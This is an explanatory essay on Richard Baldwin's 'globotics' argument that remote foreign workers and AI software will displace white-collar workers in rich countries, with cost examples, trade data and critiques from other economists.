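# Globotics and the Displacement of White-Collar Work by Remote Workers and AI

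## Tasks, jobs and the cost of office work done at a distance

The economist Richard Baldwin uses "globotics", a blend of globalisation and robotics, to describe how lower-paid workers abroad and software are taking on part of the work of office staff in rich countries at the same time. Baldwin (2019), in *Digital technology and telemigration*, called working remotely for an office in another country "telemigration". In *The Globotics Upheaval*, published the same year, he argued that telemigration and software together would displace white-collar workers faster than new jobs could appear. Some critics think distance still protects most professionals, while others expect software to take work from people abroad before it takes much from people in rich countries.

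Much of the debate is about what a firm pays to have an office task done at home, abroad or by a machine. The debate is confused because people don't distinguish between the work that could move, the work that has moved, and what then happened to the workers.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, defines a task as a unit of work that produces output, and a skill as a worker's ability to do tasks. A job is a bundle of tasks. For example, a bookkeeper enters invoices, chases missing ones, queries odd payments and explains a bad month to the owner. Each task can stay with the bookkeeper or go to a lower-paid worker elsewhere, to software, or to a person using software, whether in the same office or in Manila.

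In Autor's framework, a task goes to the cheapest supplier, whether that is domestic labour, foreign labour or a machine. A task that a machine can do may therefore still go to people. Autor notes that Nissan used robots heavily in Japan but far more sparingly in India, where the robots could do the same work but wages were about a tenth of the Japanese level.

Tasks can't always be separated easily from the rest of a job, though. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, point out that labour markets price jobs, not tasks, so AI's effect on an occupation depends on how much it costs to separate the bundle of tasks that makes up the job. When the bundle is weak, AI takes over a task and the remaining job gets narrower, but when it is strong, AI makes the worker better at the whole job and the worker stays. For example, data entry is hard to separate from a bookkeeper's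 other work if she spots an unusual payment only because she entered the other four hundred. Jobs can also change when AI fully automates none of their tasks. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) argues that AI alters the cost of coordinating tasks and passing context between workers, which can be enough to split jobs and regroup their tasks.

In *Trading Tasks*, Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) distinguish offshoring from outsourcing, though people often use the terms interchangeably. They define offshoring as doing a task in a different country from the firm's headquarters, and outsourcing as buying it under contract from an unrelated firm. A London bank that staffs its own office in Bangalore is offshoring but not outsourcing. If it hires a payroll company in Leeds, it is outsourcing but not offshoring, and if it hires one in Manila, it is doing both.

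Confusing exposure with displacement is a more serious mistake. AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Displacement is a fall in demand for particular workers because someone or something else now does their tasks. A lawyer, for example, can have a highly exposed job and still gain clients. *AI and jobs*, a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), objects that exposure measures capture only whether automation is feasible, and leave out the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether firms adopt it and how fast.

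### Substitutes and complements

When an input gets cheaper, firms use less of its substitutes and more of its complements. Self-checkout machines substitute for cashiers, in an example from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, while autopilot complements pilots. Often one technology replaces some of a worker's tasks and complements others. Autor gives the example of airline gate agents, who were replaced by machines in handing out boarding passes but could now find a stranded passenger another flight in moments.

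*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) compares 500 groups of US workers, sorted by traits such as education, age and sex, from 1980 to 2016. A 10% loss of tasks to automation went with a 12% fall in a group's relative wage and an 8.2% fall in hours worked per person. A 10% gain in new tasks went with a rise of 8.5% in relative wages and 26% in hours. Because these figures compare groups with one another, they don't show whether workers as a whole gained or lost. The automation studied also predates language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT).

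Offshoring, too, can both help and hurt workers at home. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg show that when sending tasks abroad gets cheaper, firms save money on every task already done there. The saving works like a rise in the productivity of the home workers who do the remaining tasks, so firms want more of them. But people whose tasks have just moved abroad need new work, which can push wages down. The gain is small when few tasks have moved and can outweigh the loss when many have. By that logic, professions whose work has only begun to move abroad are worst off. The model also assumes that everyone who loses a task finds other work, but Baldwin doubts this can happen fast enough.

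### The old rule about routine work

For a couple of decades, economists had a fairly good rule for which tasks machines would take over. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them down. They cited Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. Most adults could read a scrawled cheque, for example, but no one could fully specify how. The three economists expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and complement them in problem-solving and complex communication. They had good evidence for this. Routine work shrank from the 1970s on, mostly in industries that computerised quickly, and their model could explain about 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates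 between 1970 and 1998.

The rule also roughly applied to offshoring. Autor noted that a task someone can write down as instructions may also be easy to send abroad, because the instructions cost little to send.

Language models have cast doubt on this. In 2003, Autor and colleagues quoted a computer scientist on how language programs failed on idioms and metaphors. Current models learn implicit rules from vast amounts of text, so they can draft persuasive letters without anyone having specified what makes a letter persuasive. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) describes this as AI acquiring and applying tacit knowledge, in Polanyi's sense.

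Two newer distinctions could replace the old one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues sort tasks into simple and complex ones, by how much knowledge and context they need, how clear the goal is and how far they depend on other tasks. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, separate work by whether it can be measured. Neither distinction has the track record of the old one. We can also no longer assume that software and foreign workers threaten the same tasks, since a worker in Manila who doesn't know the firm may still need explicit instructions that a language model can do without. The cost of automating a task and the cost of offshoring it therefore need separate estimates.

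### What a firm compares

The choice between a person and AI for a single task depends mostly on cost. A person costs the hourly wage multiplied by the hours needed and by a mark-up for coordination and errors, such as briefing calls and incorrect pages. AI costs its own price plus the cost of the checker's time, and the same mark-up applies to that time if the checker is remote.

In a hypothetical example, a local worker costs $50 an hour and needs one hour to do a task. A remote worker costs $15 an hour, needs an hour and a half, and carries a 40% mark-up. AI costs $2 a task.

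| Who does the task (hypothetical) | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Local worker | $50 × 1 hour | $50.00 |
| Remote worker | $15 × 1.5 hours × 1.4 | $31.50 |
| AI, with 20 minutes of local checking | $2 + $50 × 1/3 hour | about $18.70 |
| AI, with 30 minutes of remote checking | $2 + $15 × 1/2 hour × 1.4 | $12.50 |
| AI, with a full hour of local checking | $2 + $50 × 1 hour | $52.00 |

The cheapest row combines both halves of globotics, a person abroad and a machine. The most expensive row also uses AI but saves no money. Doubling the $2 would not change the ranking.

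The remote worker's row follows a rule in Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's model, where a firm sends a task abroad if doing so lowers its wage bill after counting the extra labour that distance requires. In the example, distance multiplies the labour by 2.1 (1.5 × 1.4), but the home wage is 3.3 times the foreign one, so the task goes abroad. The multiplier depends on how well rules can describe the task, whether someone has to deliver it in person and how easily the result can be sent. Actual wage gaps can be far wider. Baldwin estimated that an economics professor in Zurich earned about 20 times as much as one in Manila, a gap that could offset a lot of extra labour caused by misunderstandings.

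### The cost of checking

A price of $2 is realistic. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 220 professional tasks from 44 occupations. Their averages imply a running cost of about $1.92 per task. They put the net value of the model's work at about $72 per task, but that figure doesn't account for human checking. Another AI model decided which outputs were good enough, and agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons.

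The tasks came from GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from the work of experienced professionals, and its makers did count the checking. In Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a task took an expert 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, or $86. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its attempt for 1/474 of the expert's cost, which is less than a dollar. Now suppose the expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it falls short. The expected cost is:

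AI price + review cost + (1 − success rate) × cost of doing it by hand

Graders preferred GPT-5's version to the human one 39% of the time, so the expected cost per task is about $307, made up of $0.76 for the model, $86 for review and a 61% chance of paying a person $361 to do the work. Including review and rework reduces GPT-5's cost advantage from 474-fold to 1.18-fold. With the older GPT-4o, the firm would have spent more than if it had given the work to a person from the start.

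GPT-5 is now an old model, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that success rates rose steadily from one OpenAI model to the next. But even a model that never failed would cost $87 a task if the review took as long, about a quarter of the expert's price. Their calculation probably overstates the cost of using AI because it assumes that every losing output is completely redone, when the most common verdict on GPT-5's failures was that they were acceptable but weaker than the human work. It also leaves out rare disasters, which would raise the cost. In the hypothetical example, if a quarter of the AI's outputs are useless and the local worker does those tasks from scratch, the cost rises from $18.70 to about $31.20, close to the remote worker's cost.

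A firm partly decides how long checking takes. In the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), each further degree of checking costs more than the last. A glance catches the obvious errors, but catching the rest means recomputing figures or asking a specialist. A firm can always spend less on checking by letting more errors through. Catalini and colleagues expect many to do so, because computing keeps making AI cheaper while checking still takes human time. Their argument is theoretical, but the incentive is clear.

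Checking takes less effort per step when AI does several steps in a row. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps as a chain, a person checks only the report, which takes the same effort as if AI had done only the drafting. But the chain is more likely to contain an error than a single step. A firm may even give AI a step that a human would do more cheaply in isolation, to avoid breaking the chain.

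This is another reason not to rely on an exposure score alone. Demirer and colleagues found less use of AI in workflows where the exposed steps were scattered than in those where they were adjacent, even when the share of exposed steps was the same. Their model also includes a cost for every hand-off between workers, which is one part of the 40% mark-up in the example.

### Which number each side disputes

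Baldwin's case for telemigration rests on the multiplier of 2.1, which he expects better translation, video and collaboration software to lower. At a multiplier of one, the remote worker in the example would cost $15. Those who consider remote workers weak substitutes for professionals think the multiplier is large and will be hard to reduce. It would have to exceed 3.3 for the local worker to cost less, which seems high for data entry but not for a job whose value lies in knowing the client. AI can also reduce the local worker's hours. The experts in Zeinali and colleagues' data took about 23% less time when they used AI, and a saving of that size would cut the local cost from $50 to $38.50 without the firm moving any work to remote workers.

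The view that AI will replace offshore workers first assumes that its output can be checked quickly at home. With less than about 35 minutes of local checking, AI costs less than the remote worker's $31.50. Work that a firm has already managed to specify and send abroad is plausibly quick to check. Those who think AI makes remote workers more competitive expect something like the $12.50 row. At these wages, a remote checker can take up to 2.4 times as long as a local one and still cost less. The remote checker loses this advantage if checking needs local knowledge they lack, since a half-hour check could then take an hour and a half, as long as the task itself. Those who doubt that AI will save firms much on professional work expect something like the $52 row, where the checker has to redo most of the thinking.

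## Baldwin's argument that remote workers and software will displace office workers

Baldwin expects the costs of distance to fall, based on his reading of the history of globalisation. He sets out this reading in full in *Globotics and macroeconomics* (Baldwin, 2022), a paper for a European Central Bank (ECB) forum. Firms profit by making things where they are cheap and selling them where they are expensive, but three costs limit this: moving goods, communicating know-how, and bringing people face to face. While one of these costs is high, activities that could happen in different countries stay "bundled" in one. When it falls far enough, the activities spread to different countries, which Baldwin calls an unbundling.

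### Three unbundlings

| When | Cost that fell | What came apart |
|---|---|---|
| From about 1820 | Moving goods, thanks to steam power | Making goods and consuming them |
| From about 1990 | Communicating know-how, thanks to information technology | The stages of making a product, once all in one factory |
| Now under way | Bringing people face to face, thanks to digital technology | A worker's services and the worker |

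Steam power let people buy goods from far away, and the countries that industrialised early pulled ahead. By 1990 the G7's share of world GDP had risen from a fifth to two thirds. Then information technology let firms run one production process across several countries, so they moved some stages to low-wage countries and took their know-how with them. A General Motors plant in Mexico, for example, combines the company's technology with Mexican wages. The G7's share of world manufacturing fell from 66% to 38% by 2014, and six countries, chiefly China, gained nearly all of the share it lost.

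Baldwin thinks office workers are now roughly where factory workers were in 1990. He came to this view gradually. In 2006, he still treated office offshoring as a late part of the factory unbundling. His 2016 book *The Great Convergence* allowed for a further unbundling only "if face-to-face costs plunge". In slides for the ECB, Baldwin (2018) listed labour as "Future Globalisation", after goods and know-how.

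Two earlier episodes aren't much to extrapolate from, and each needed a particular technology to set it off. The argument therefore depends on whether a technology is now lowering the cost of face-to-face contact, as steam lowered the cost of moving freight.

### Technologies that make remote workers less remote

Freelance platforms help firms find, manage and pay strangers abroad. In a 2019 interview with the US radio programme The World, Baldwin compared Upwork, the largest platform, to eBay. He also described how web development already worked. A coordinator hires a coder in one country and a designer in another, and they work together on screen all day in a kind of virtual office. They build the site quickly and for far less than it would cost in California or Germany. Baldwin expected many other kinds of office work to go the same way.

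Companies can use platforms to hire remote workers on a small scale. In an interview for eTrade for all's *Globalisation, Robotics and Pathways to Development*, Baldwin also pointed to outsourcing multinationals, such as India's Infosys, and to the service equivalent of an overseas factory.

Machine translation widens the pool of remote workers to include people who don't speak the client's language. Baldwin cited standard estimates that a common language raises trade by more than 50%. Telepresence equipment makes a distant colleague seem to be in the room. Large banks have built rooms for it, and doctors in US hospitals have talked to patients through a screen on a robot they steer remotely.

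Ordinary telecommuting also matters, because a firm that has learned to manage staff working from home has learned much of what it needs to manage staff abroad. Baldwin told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, that employers would gain most by hiring people who could do "more or less what you can" for a tenth of the price. He expected time zones to shape who worked for whom, with South Americans serving North American firms and Africans serving European ones. At that price, the multiplier in the earlier cost example would have to exceed ten, rather than 3.3, for the local worker to cost less.

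### Software that does office tasks

Baldwin uses the term "white-collar robots" for software that does office tasks only people could do before. He explains how they became possible using the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between slow, conscious thinking, such as working out a 15% tip, and fast, instinctive thinking, such as telling a car from a bus. This distinction is close to the one Autor, Levy and Murnane drew between routine and non-routine work, and Baldwin claimed that machine learning had begun to let software do non-routine work. He dates the breakthrough to 2016 and 2017, when data sets and computing power became large enough.

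One of his examples was an email to his phone company, Swisscom, asking to add the US to his subscription for ten days. A person once had to read the email, work out what the customer wanted, change the subscription in one database and update the bill in another. Robotic process automation, software that operates other programs much as a clerk would, could now do all of it.

Newspapers had similar tools, such as the Washington Post's Heliograf, which wrote simple stories about the 2016 Olympics. Some US parole boards used a program called Compas to estimate how likely an inmate was to break parole. The chief scientist of the company behind it said that boards should overrule it in 8% to 15% of cases, so someone still had to look at each case to find those.

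These tools were narrow by today's standards, and ChatGPT was still almost four years away when the book came out.

### The mismatch of speeds

The central claim of *The Globotics Upheaval* is that if digital technology displaces jobs much faster than people and institutions can create new ones, the result is upheaval and then a political backlash. Slides by Baldwin (2021), in *The Globotics Upheaval*, add a physical reason to expect speed. Trade in office work moves electrons rather than matter, so it can double much more quickly than trade in goods, which needs ships and ports to grow.

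A made-up example shows why the speed of job losses matters. Suppose 30 of every 100 office workers lose their jobs, and two of them can find new work each year. If the losses are spread over 15 years, at two a year, everyone moves straight into a new job. If they are spread over five years, at six a year, 20 people are out of work after the fifth year, and it takes another ten years for them all to find jobs. In both cases, all 30 have new jobs by year 15. This is how Baldwin could describe himself to The World as "a pessimist in the short run and an optimist in the long run".

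Baldwin worried most about the years in between. Office workers had never faced this kind of competition, and he thought they might ally with factory workers who had already lost out to China and to robots. He thought the result could resemble France's yellow-vest protests, only larger and faster. He admired Denmark's approach, in which firms hire and fire freely while the government helps displaced workers with income, retraining and the cost of moving. In the example, such a policy would raise the number of people who find new work each year.

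The weak point in Baldwin's argument is the assumption that firms adopt technology as fast as engineers improve it. Contracts, budgets, training and habit slow both the creation of new jobs and the removal of old ones, so it isn't obvious that old jobs must disappear much faster than new ones appear. Baldwin's argument requires displacement to avoid the institutional delays that hold back job creation. That is plausible for a freelancer whose client can stop sending work, but less so for a permanent employee.

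Displacement might also be hard to see. In the 2022 paper, Baldwin suggested that steady jobs could become precarious instead of disappearing, in which case much of the damage would not show up in the unemployment rate.

### Sheltered jobs, and how soon

Baldwin advised people to review their own tasks and get good at whatever neither telemigrants nor AI could do. He thought AI was bad at managing and motivating people, at creativity, at ethics and at unfamiliar situations. He told Knowledge at Wharton that machine learning needs a clear question and a clear outcome, so the safest parts of a job are those where neither is clear. Catalini and colleagues later made a similar distinction between work that can be measured and work that can't.

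By this reasoning, more education is no longer enough to protect workers from being replaced. A degree used to lead to professions where machines and foreign workers could not compete. Baldwin now thought that drawing architectural plans or searching legal documents for evidence was much easier to replace than managing people.

Baldwin made few firm claims about how quickly displacement would happen. Nelson (2019) noted that the book echoed warnings that automation could displace 800 million jobs over roughly the next decade. But Baldwin told Knowledge at Wharton that the forecasts he had surveyed ranged from frighteningly fast to manageable, that he had nothing to add to them, and that he didn't think the experts really knew. "I am not predicting we are going to have a huge upheaval," he said, though he considered very fast displacement a serious possibility.

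Describing the upheaval as a serious possibility is more sensible than the book's title, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a decade without upheaval would not refute it. A better test is whether people in the occupations where software and remote workers spread fastest lose work faster than they find it.

### Why intermediate services are the way in

By 2022 Baldwin had a more specific account of how foreign workers would enter rich-country offices. He expected them to provide intermediate services, which firms use as inputs to whatever they sell, such as bookkeeping, screening CVs, checking contracts and writing software. A company that manages flats, for example, can send its back-office work abroad even though its tenants can't import the upkeep of their flats.

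Governments find it hard to tax services at the border, so they protect them mainly through regulation, and most of the rules cover only the sale to the final customer. In the US, anyone selling accounting services has to meet strict requirements, but the accountant can hire almost anybody, anywhere, to match a client's travel expenses to the receipts, as long as the accountant takes responsibility for the quality. This is a convincing argument that the law allows remote hiring, but it leaves the cost uncertain, because professionals who are responsible for the work have good reason to check it.

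Since the law is mostly not an obstacle, the main remaining barrier is the technical and social difficulty of working with people who are far away. Baldwin believes this barrier is high and falling fast. He put barriers to most services trade two or three orders of magnitude above those for goods. Taken literally, this means services would face a barrier of 300% to 3,000% where goods face 3%, which seems too high. But the argument depends only on the barrier having a lot of room to fall, not on the exact ratio.

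Baldwin also did not expect a shortage of remote workers. A country that wants to export cars has to build factories, but every country already has bookkeepers and programmers who work for local firms. The phrase "no capacity constraint" in the paper's abstract overstates this point, because those workers already have employers, and their wages would rise as foreign firms competed for them.

Wages abroad would have to rise a long way to remove the incentive to hire remote workers there. Baldwin reported that US wages in occupations that people can do remotely were on average about 16 times Colombian ones. He called such wage differences "probably the largest unexploited arbitrage left in today's world". The Colombian comparison matches workers by occupation but not by skill, so some of the gap may reflect productivity. Online freelancers earned about $4.90 an hour on average in International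 Labour Organization data that Baldwin cited. That comes to roughly $10,000 a year for full-time work, which he noted is a comfortable middle-class income in most countries.

### The trade figures

As evidence, Baldwin used trade in "other commercial services", which covers all services except travel and transport and makes up about 60% of world services trade. Between 1990 and 2020 this trade grew elevenfold while trade in goods grew fivefold, and its share of all trade rose from 9% to 20%. Elevenfold growth over 30 years is about 8% a year, which is fast but less dramatic than Baldwin's language about digital technology might suggest.

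The category is also a poor measure of telemigration. It includes the work of Indian IT firms and Philippine call centres, but also banking, royalties and payments to Apple's App Store. The US, the UK, Ireland, Germany and the Netherlands together sold about 40% of the total in 2019. India and China sold about 5% each, though their exports had almost tripled since 2005.

Official trade statistics don't separate intermediate services, which businesses use as inputs, from final ones, so Baldwin used OECD estimates. These put intermediates at about two thirds of the euro area's imports of business services in 2018. The potential domestic market is much larger. In France, intermediate services came to 30% of gross output in 2018, up from 25% in 1995, while manufactured inputs fell from 14% to 11%.

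Baldwin also checked whether the same jobs faced both threats. He sorted US occupations by two existing scores, which measured how much of the work people could do from home and how easily machines could do it. Only about 11 million workers, roughly a tenth of those he counted, were in jobs that scored high on both, and most of them were general clerks. Another 20 million, including teachers and computer engineers, had jobs that suited telework but not automation, while 57 million, including cooks and factory workers, had jobs that suited automation but not telework. But the automation score dates from 2013, and language models have probably moved many of the 20 million into the group that faces both threats.

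Baldwin had planned to end by estimating how much all this would hold down consumer prices, but gave up. Statisticians don't collect prices for imported services, and many of the services people buy, such as housing and local transport, can't cross a border. He described the paper as a sales pitch for the research that would be needed.

Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Deconstructing Deglobalization*, again argued that globalisation had not ended but had moved from goods to services. Topalova, in *Discussion of Richard Baldwin's "Globotics, Macroeconomics and Development"*, objected that a later version of the argument simply assumed barriers to services would keep falling, even though globalisation faced significant headwinds. She showed forecasts in which trade, including services, stayed flat as a share of GDP. Her objection is fair for policy barriers, but it matters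 less if, as Baldwin thinks, the main barrier is the difficulty of working together at a distance, which governments can't easily restore.

### What Petrongolo added about the workers

The labour economist Barbara Petrongolo discussed the 2022 paper at the ECB forum. She agreed with much of it, including its call for better data, but her comments complicate Baldwin's account of what would happen to workers. He had compared the coming change to the "China shock", the loss of factory jobs in rich countries to Chinese imports, and thought the coming change could be much larger.

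Petrongolo pointed out that the effects of the China shock varied widely from place to place. She cited figures from Dorn and Levell showing that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker lowered manufacturing's share of employment by 0.1 percentage points in Germany and Norway, 0.6 in the US, 1 in the UK and 2.1 in Spain. She thought that help finding new work had probably limited the losses in Germany and Norway, while Spain's many fixed-term contracts had worsened the losses there. If she is right, a country's labour-market policies could matter as much as the technology, which supports Baldwin's enthusiasm for Denmark but makes a single forecast for all rich countries unwise.

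Consumers also gained from cheaper goods. Petrongolo cited calculations by Jaravel and Sager that US consumers gained more than enough to compensate the workers who lost jobs and earnings. However, those workers are not compensated automatically.

She expected the people hurt by services trade to be better educated and more concentrated in cities than those hurt by the China shock, with the losses split more evenly between men and women. Since every industry uses services, the effects could spread well beyond the firms that compete directly with imports.

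Muñoz's most direct evidence came from "posted" workers, whom a firm in one European Union country sends to do a job in another. She found that Belgian firms lost an average of one domestic job for every three posted workers they used, while the wages of domestic staff did not change. This ratio may not apply to remote bookkeepers, because posted workers are physically present and mostly build, clean and drive.

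### From replacing workers to levelling them up

In 2019 Baldwin expected both software and foreign workers to take work from office staff. By December 2024 he had changed his mind about software. In *Unexpected consequences of GenAI for globalisation*, Baldwin (2024) argued that generative AI, which produces text and images, "does not work on its own" and therefore helps workers instead of replacing them. He compared it to Microsoft Office, in that every firm would use it to stay competitive and none would get far ahead by doing so.

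Baldwin conjectured that firms wouldn't simply cut staff once everyone worked faster, because offices leave a great deal undone. A toaster factory makes a standard product in an optimised way, but a team writing a report on the market for toasters makes messy compromises to meet its deadline, and would use any extra time to write a better report. He asked his audience whether their laptops and smartphones let them finish the day's work any earlier. The idea fits a consultancy better than a payroll office, where the work is finished once everyone has been paid.

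Baldwin had more evidence for his argument about trade. In an experiment with 750 Boston Consulting Group staff, ChatGPT cut task time by 25% and raised quality by 40%, and the least skilled people gained most. Baldwin's own experiment with American and South African freelancers had similar results. If AI raises foreign workers' skills more than domestic workers' while the wage gap stays the same, foreign workers become better substitutes for domestic ones.

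In the earlier cost example, a local worker costs $50 a task and a remote one costs $31.50. If AI saves the local worker 20% of the time and the remote worker 40%, their costs fall to $40 and $18.90. The local worker then costs 2.1 times as much as the remote one, up from 1.6 times, despite working faster than before.

That is hard to reconcile with Baldwin's other conclusion, that AI would raise middle-class incomes with little job displacement. To illustrate it, he supposed that AI raises skills by 10% for high earners and 30% for low earners, and that incomes rise by the same amounts. Incomes would rise that much only if competition didn't push pay down, yet in the same slides he told the audience to expect "a global tidal wave of talent". Baldwin had ruled out only displacement by software working alone. He still predicted competition from foreigners who use the software, though he now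 stressed how much they stood to gain.

Consistent with this expectation, Baldwin (2024) reported in July that modern service exports had grown since 2016 by 59% in emerging economies and 41% in developed ones. He warned English speakers to expect much tougher competition as simultaneous speech translation improved.

### Restructured jobs instead of fewer jobs

In a 2026 talk written up by IMA India, a forum for business executives, Baldwin argued that AI would destroy job descriptions but was unlikely to reduce the total number of jobs. He offered this as a provocation, not a forecast. He reasoned that technology reduces the number of workers needed for each unit of output, but also lowers prices and improves quality, so people buy more. In the 19th century, demand for manufactured goods grew faster than productivity, so factories hired more workers. From the late 20th century, information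 technology pushed people out of manufacturing, but they moved into services and total employment did not fall.

If AI lets each bookkeeper do 25% more, the same work takes 20% fewer bookkeepers, and employment holds steady only if demand for bookkeeping rises by 25%. A rise that large seems unlikely for bookkeeping but quite possible for software. Baldwin accepted that some sectors could see severe disruption, but argued that displaced workers would end up in other sectors.

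This is less of a reversal than it looks, because everyone in the made-up example of 100 office workers also had a job by year 15. But Baldwin now puts much less weight on the painful years before that. He still worries about speed. In the same talk, he warned of a "Holy Cow" moment, when businesses that took a quiet early phase for safety suddenly find that the technology has moved further than they assumed. He thought AI systems that improve agents and workflows through feedback loops made this more likely.

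Baldwin also changed his account of know-how in the talk, which may matter more. In 2022 he had said that the office unbundling resembled the age of steam, because only the services crossed borders and know-how stayed where it was. By 2026 he was saying that language models spread know-how, because they learn from the work of the most skilled and best-paid professionals and anyone can then use them for a modest subscription. That is much closer to the General Motors plant in Mexico, which combined rich-country know-how with lower wages. If he is right, manufacturing is a better precedent for office work than it was in 2022, and rich-country workers fared badly in that case. Baldwin emphasised the gains in other countries. He expected middle classes to grow in cities such as Nairobi, Bogotá and Cape Town, and thought that India's advantage in English would weaken.

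Baldwin's working paper *The Global Office* (2026), subtitled "How Globalisation's Frontier is Shifting from Factories to Offices", followed in November.

### What is left of the 2019 claim

Trade has moved in the direction Baldwin predicted. Services trade has outgrown goods trade, and emerging economies' exports have grown faster than those of rich countries. But these figures don't show how many office jobs moved or what happened to the people who held them.

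Baldwin was also right that automation had reached office work, and if anything he underestimated how far it would go. He listed creativity among the sheltered skills, but by 2024 he was showing slides in which ChatGPT improved consultants' ideas for new products. Managing and motivating people still seem more likely than creativity to stay sheltered.

Baldwin's mismatch of speeds remains a central open question. In an April 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil reduced the current debate over AI and jobs to two questions: when AI will complete many work tasks reliably, and how strong and fast job creation will be. These questions describe nearly the same mismatch as Baldwin's, but without the foreign workers.

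The 2024 premise that generative AI does not work on its own has held up worst. By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Baldwin's 2026 talk addressed this by arguing that if a human still has to stay in the loop, firms may find it worthwhile to put that human in a lower-wage country.

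The value of moving the checker abroad depends on how much work is left for the human. At the wages in the cost example, the move saves $14.50 a task when checking takes half an hour, but only $1.45 when it takes three minutes. At the smaller saving, a firm would need a great many tasks to justify an overseas office.

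## The case that remote workers and AI are weak substitutes for most professionals

People buy much less from distant countries than price differences alone would suggest, so a wide wage gap isn't enough to predict how much work will move abroad. Two years after publishing *The Globotics Upheaval*, Baldwin and the trade economist Jonathan Dingel estimated what this means for office work in *Telemigration and development* (2021). They concluded that telemigration was unlikely to transform most emerging economies, and so shouldn't be much of a threat to service workers in rich ones.

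### Counting telemigrants from trade figures

Earlier estimates, such as Alan Blinder's count of US jobs that could move abroad, started from what each job involves. But a job that someone can do from home can't necessarily be done by someone in another country. An American political analyst could do the same job from home during the pandemic, but an analyst in Uruguay could take it over only if Uruguay has people with the right skills and the American client finds their work about as good.

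Baldwin and Dingel therefore used trade data to estimate the number of telemigrants. When someone does office work for a client in another country, the payment counts as trade in services, so the number of telemigrants is roughly the value of that trade divided by their average wage. In 2019 the US bought $11.13 billion of "other business services" from India, a category that includes accounting, legal work, consulting and engineering. An Indian worker earning $2.34 an hour for 2,000 hours a year made $4,680, so the trade would pay for about 2.38 million telemigrants. The same calculation gives 400,000 in Brazil, 360,000 in China and 190,000 in Canada.

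To estimate how these numbers would change if distance mattered less, they used the gravity equation, a standard tool in trade economics. In its simplest form, trade between two countries rises in proportion to the size of each economy and falls as the distance between them grows. Their version for office work is:

V = τ^(1−σ) × Y × E / (Ω × P^(1−σ))

V is what clients in one country pay office workers in another. Y is the total income of the exporting country's teleworkers, and E is what the importing country spends on such work. τ (tau) is the factor by which distance multiplies the cost of the work, like the 2.1 in the earlier cost example. σ (sigma), in the exponent, measures how readily clients switch between workers from different countries when prices change. It is greater than one, so 1−σ is negative and a higher τ means less trade.

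The other two terms account for competition. P reflects the prices of every supplier the importing country could use, and Ω (omega) reflects the exporting country's access to all its possible markets. A bookkeeper in Manila competes with bookkeepers in Bangalore and Bogotá as well as in New York. If all of them become easier to hire at once, each gains less than if only one did.

Baldwin and Dingel estimated how distance affected trade among the G20 economies between 2005 and 2019. They compared pairs of countries to separate the effect of distance from how much each country bought and sold overall. Trade in other business services was about 0.7% lower for every 1% increase in distance. This effect weakened slightly over the period, but the change was too small to distinguish from zero, and at that rate it would take decades to make an appreciable difference to trade.

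They therefore imagined a more radical change, shrinking the distance between two countries by a quarter. This would put Bangalore about as far from Palo Alto as Taipei is. US imports of these services from India would rise by 18%, adding 420,000 telemigrants in an Indian labour force of about half a billion. The 18% is a straight-line approximation. Applying the equation exactly gives about 23%, or 540,000 telemigrants, which is still a tiny share of that labour force. The model has no tipping points, so a modest fall in costs produces a modest rise in trade, which adds little because trade starts from a small base.

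But a number of workers that is tiny for India could still matter to an American profession. The US had about 1.8 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in the mid-2000s. If the 420,000 new telemigrants all did that kind of work as fast as the American clerks, they could replace nearly a quarter of them.

The count also depends heavily on whose wage we divide by. The $11.13 billion that would pay 2.38 million people in India would pay only about 134,000 Americans at $41.51 an hour, the US average for computer and mathematical jobs. The number of American jobs involved is probably between the two, because distance adds to the hours a task takes and some of the money goes to offices, equipment and profit. The "other business services" category also excludes software, which is listed separately in the trade data, so the estimate omits some of the best-known offshore work.

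### How far costs would have to fall

If foreign workers account for only a small share of a country's spending on office work, even a large percentage rise in that trade can leave their share small. Suppose the share is 0.5% and the trade elasticity is 5, so that a 1% fall in the cost of trading raises trade by about 5%. A 10% fall in that cost would multiply trade by 0.9^−5, a rise of about 69%, but the foreign share would rise only from 0.5% to about 0.85%, before other prices adjust.

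| Fall in τ, the cost of trading (hypothetical) | Trade multiplied by | Foreign share of spending, before other prices adjust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.85% |
| 20% | 3.1 | 1.5% |
| 30% | 5.9 | 3% |
| 50% | 32 | 16% |

The sceptics are right about the first two rows. The last row would be an upheaval by most standards, even if rising wages abroad held the share well below 16%. Baldwin and Dingel's shrinking of distance by a quarter is also a modest change, equal to a fall of only about 4% in the cost of trading at a trade elasticity of 5. Baldwin's 2019 argument depends on a much larger fall. In the earlier cost example, cutting the multiplier from 2.1 to one would be a fall of 52%.

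The gravity equation rules out an upheaval caused by small improvements, but not one caused by a large fall in the cost of working at a distance. The disagreement is mostly about how far that cost can fall, which the equation does not determine.

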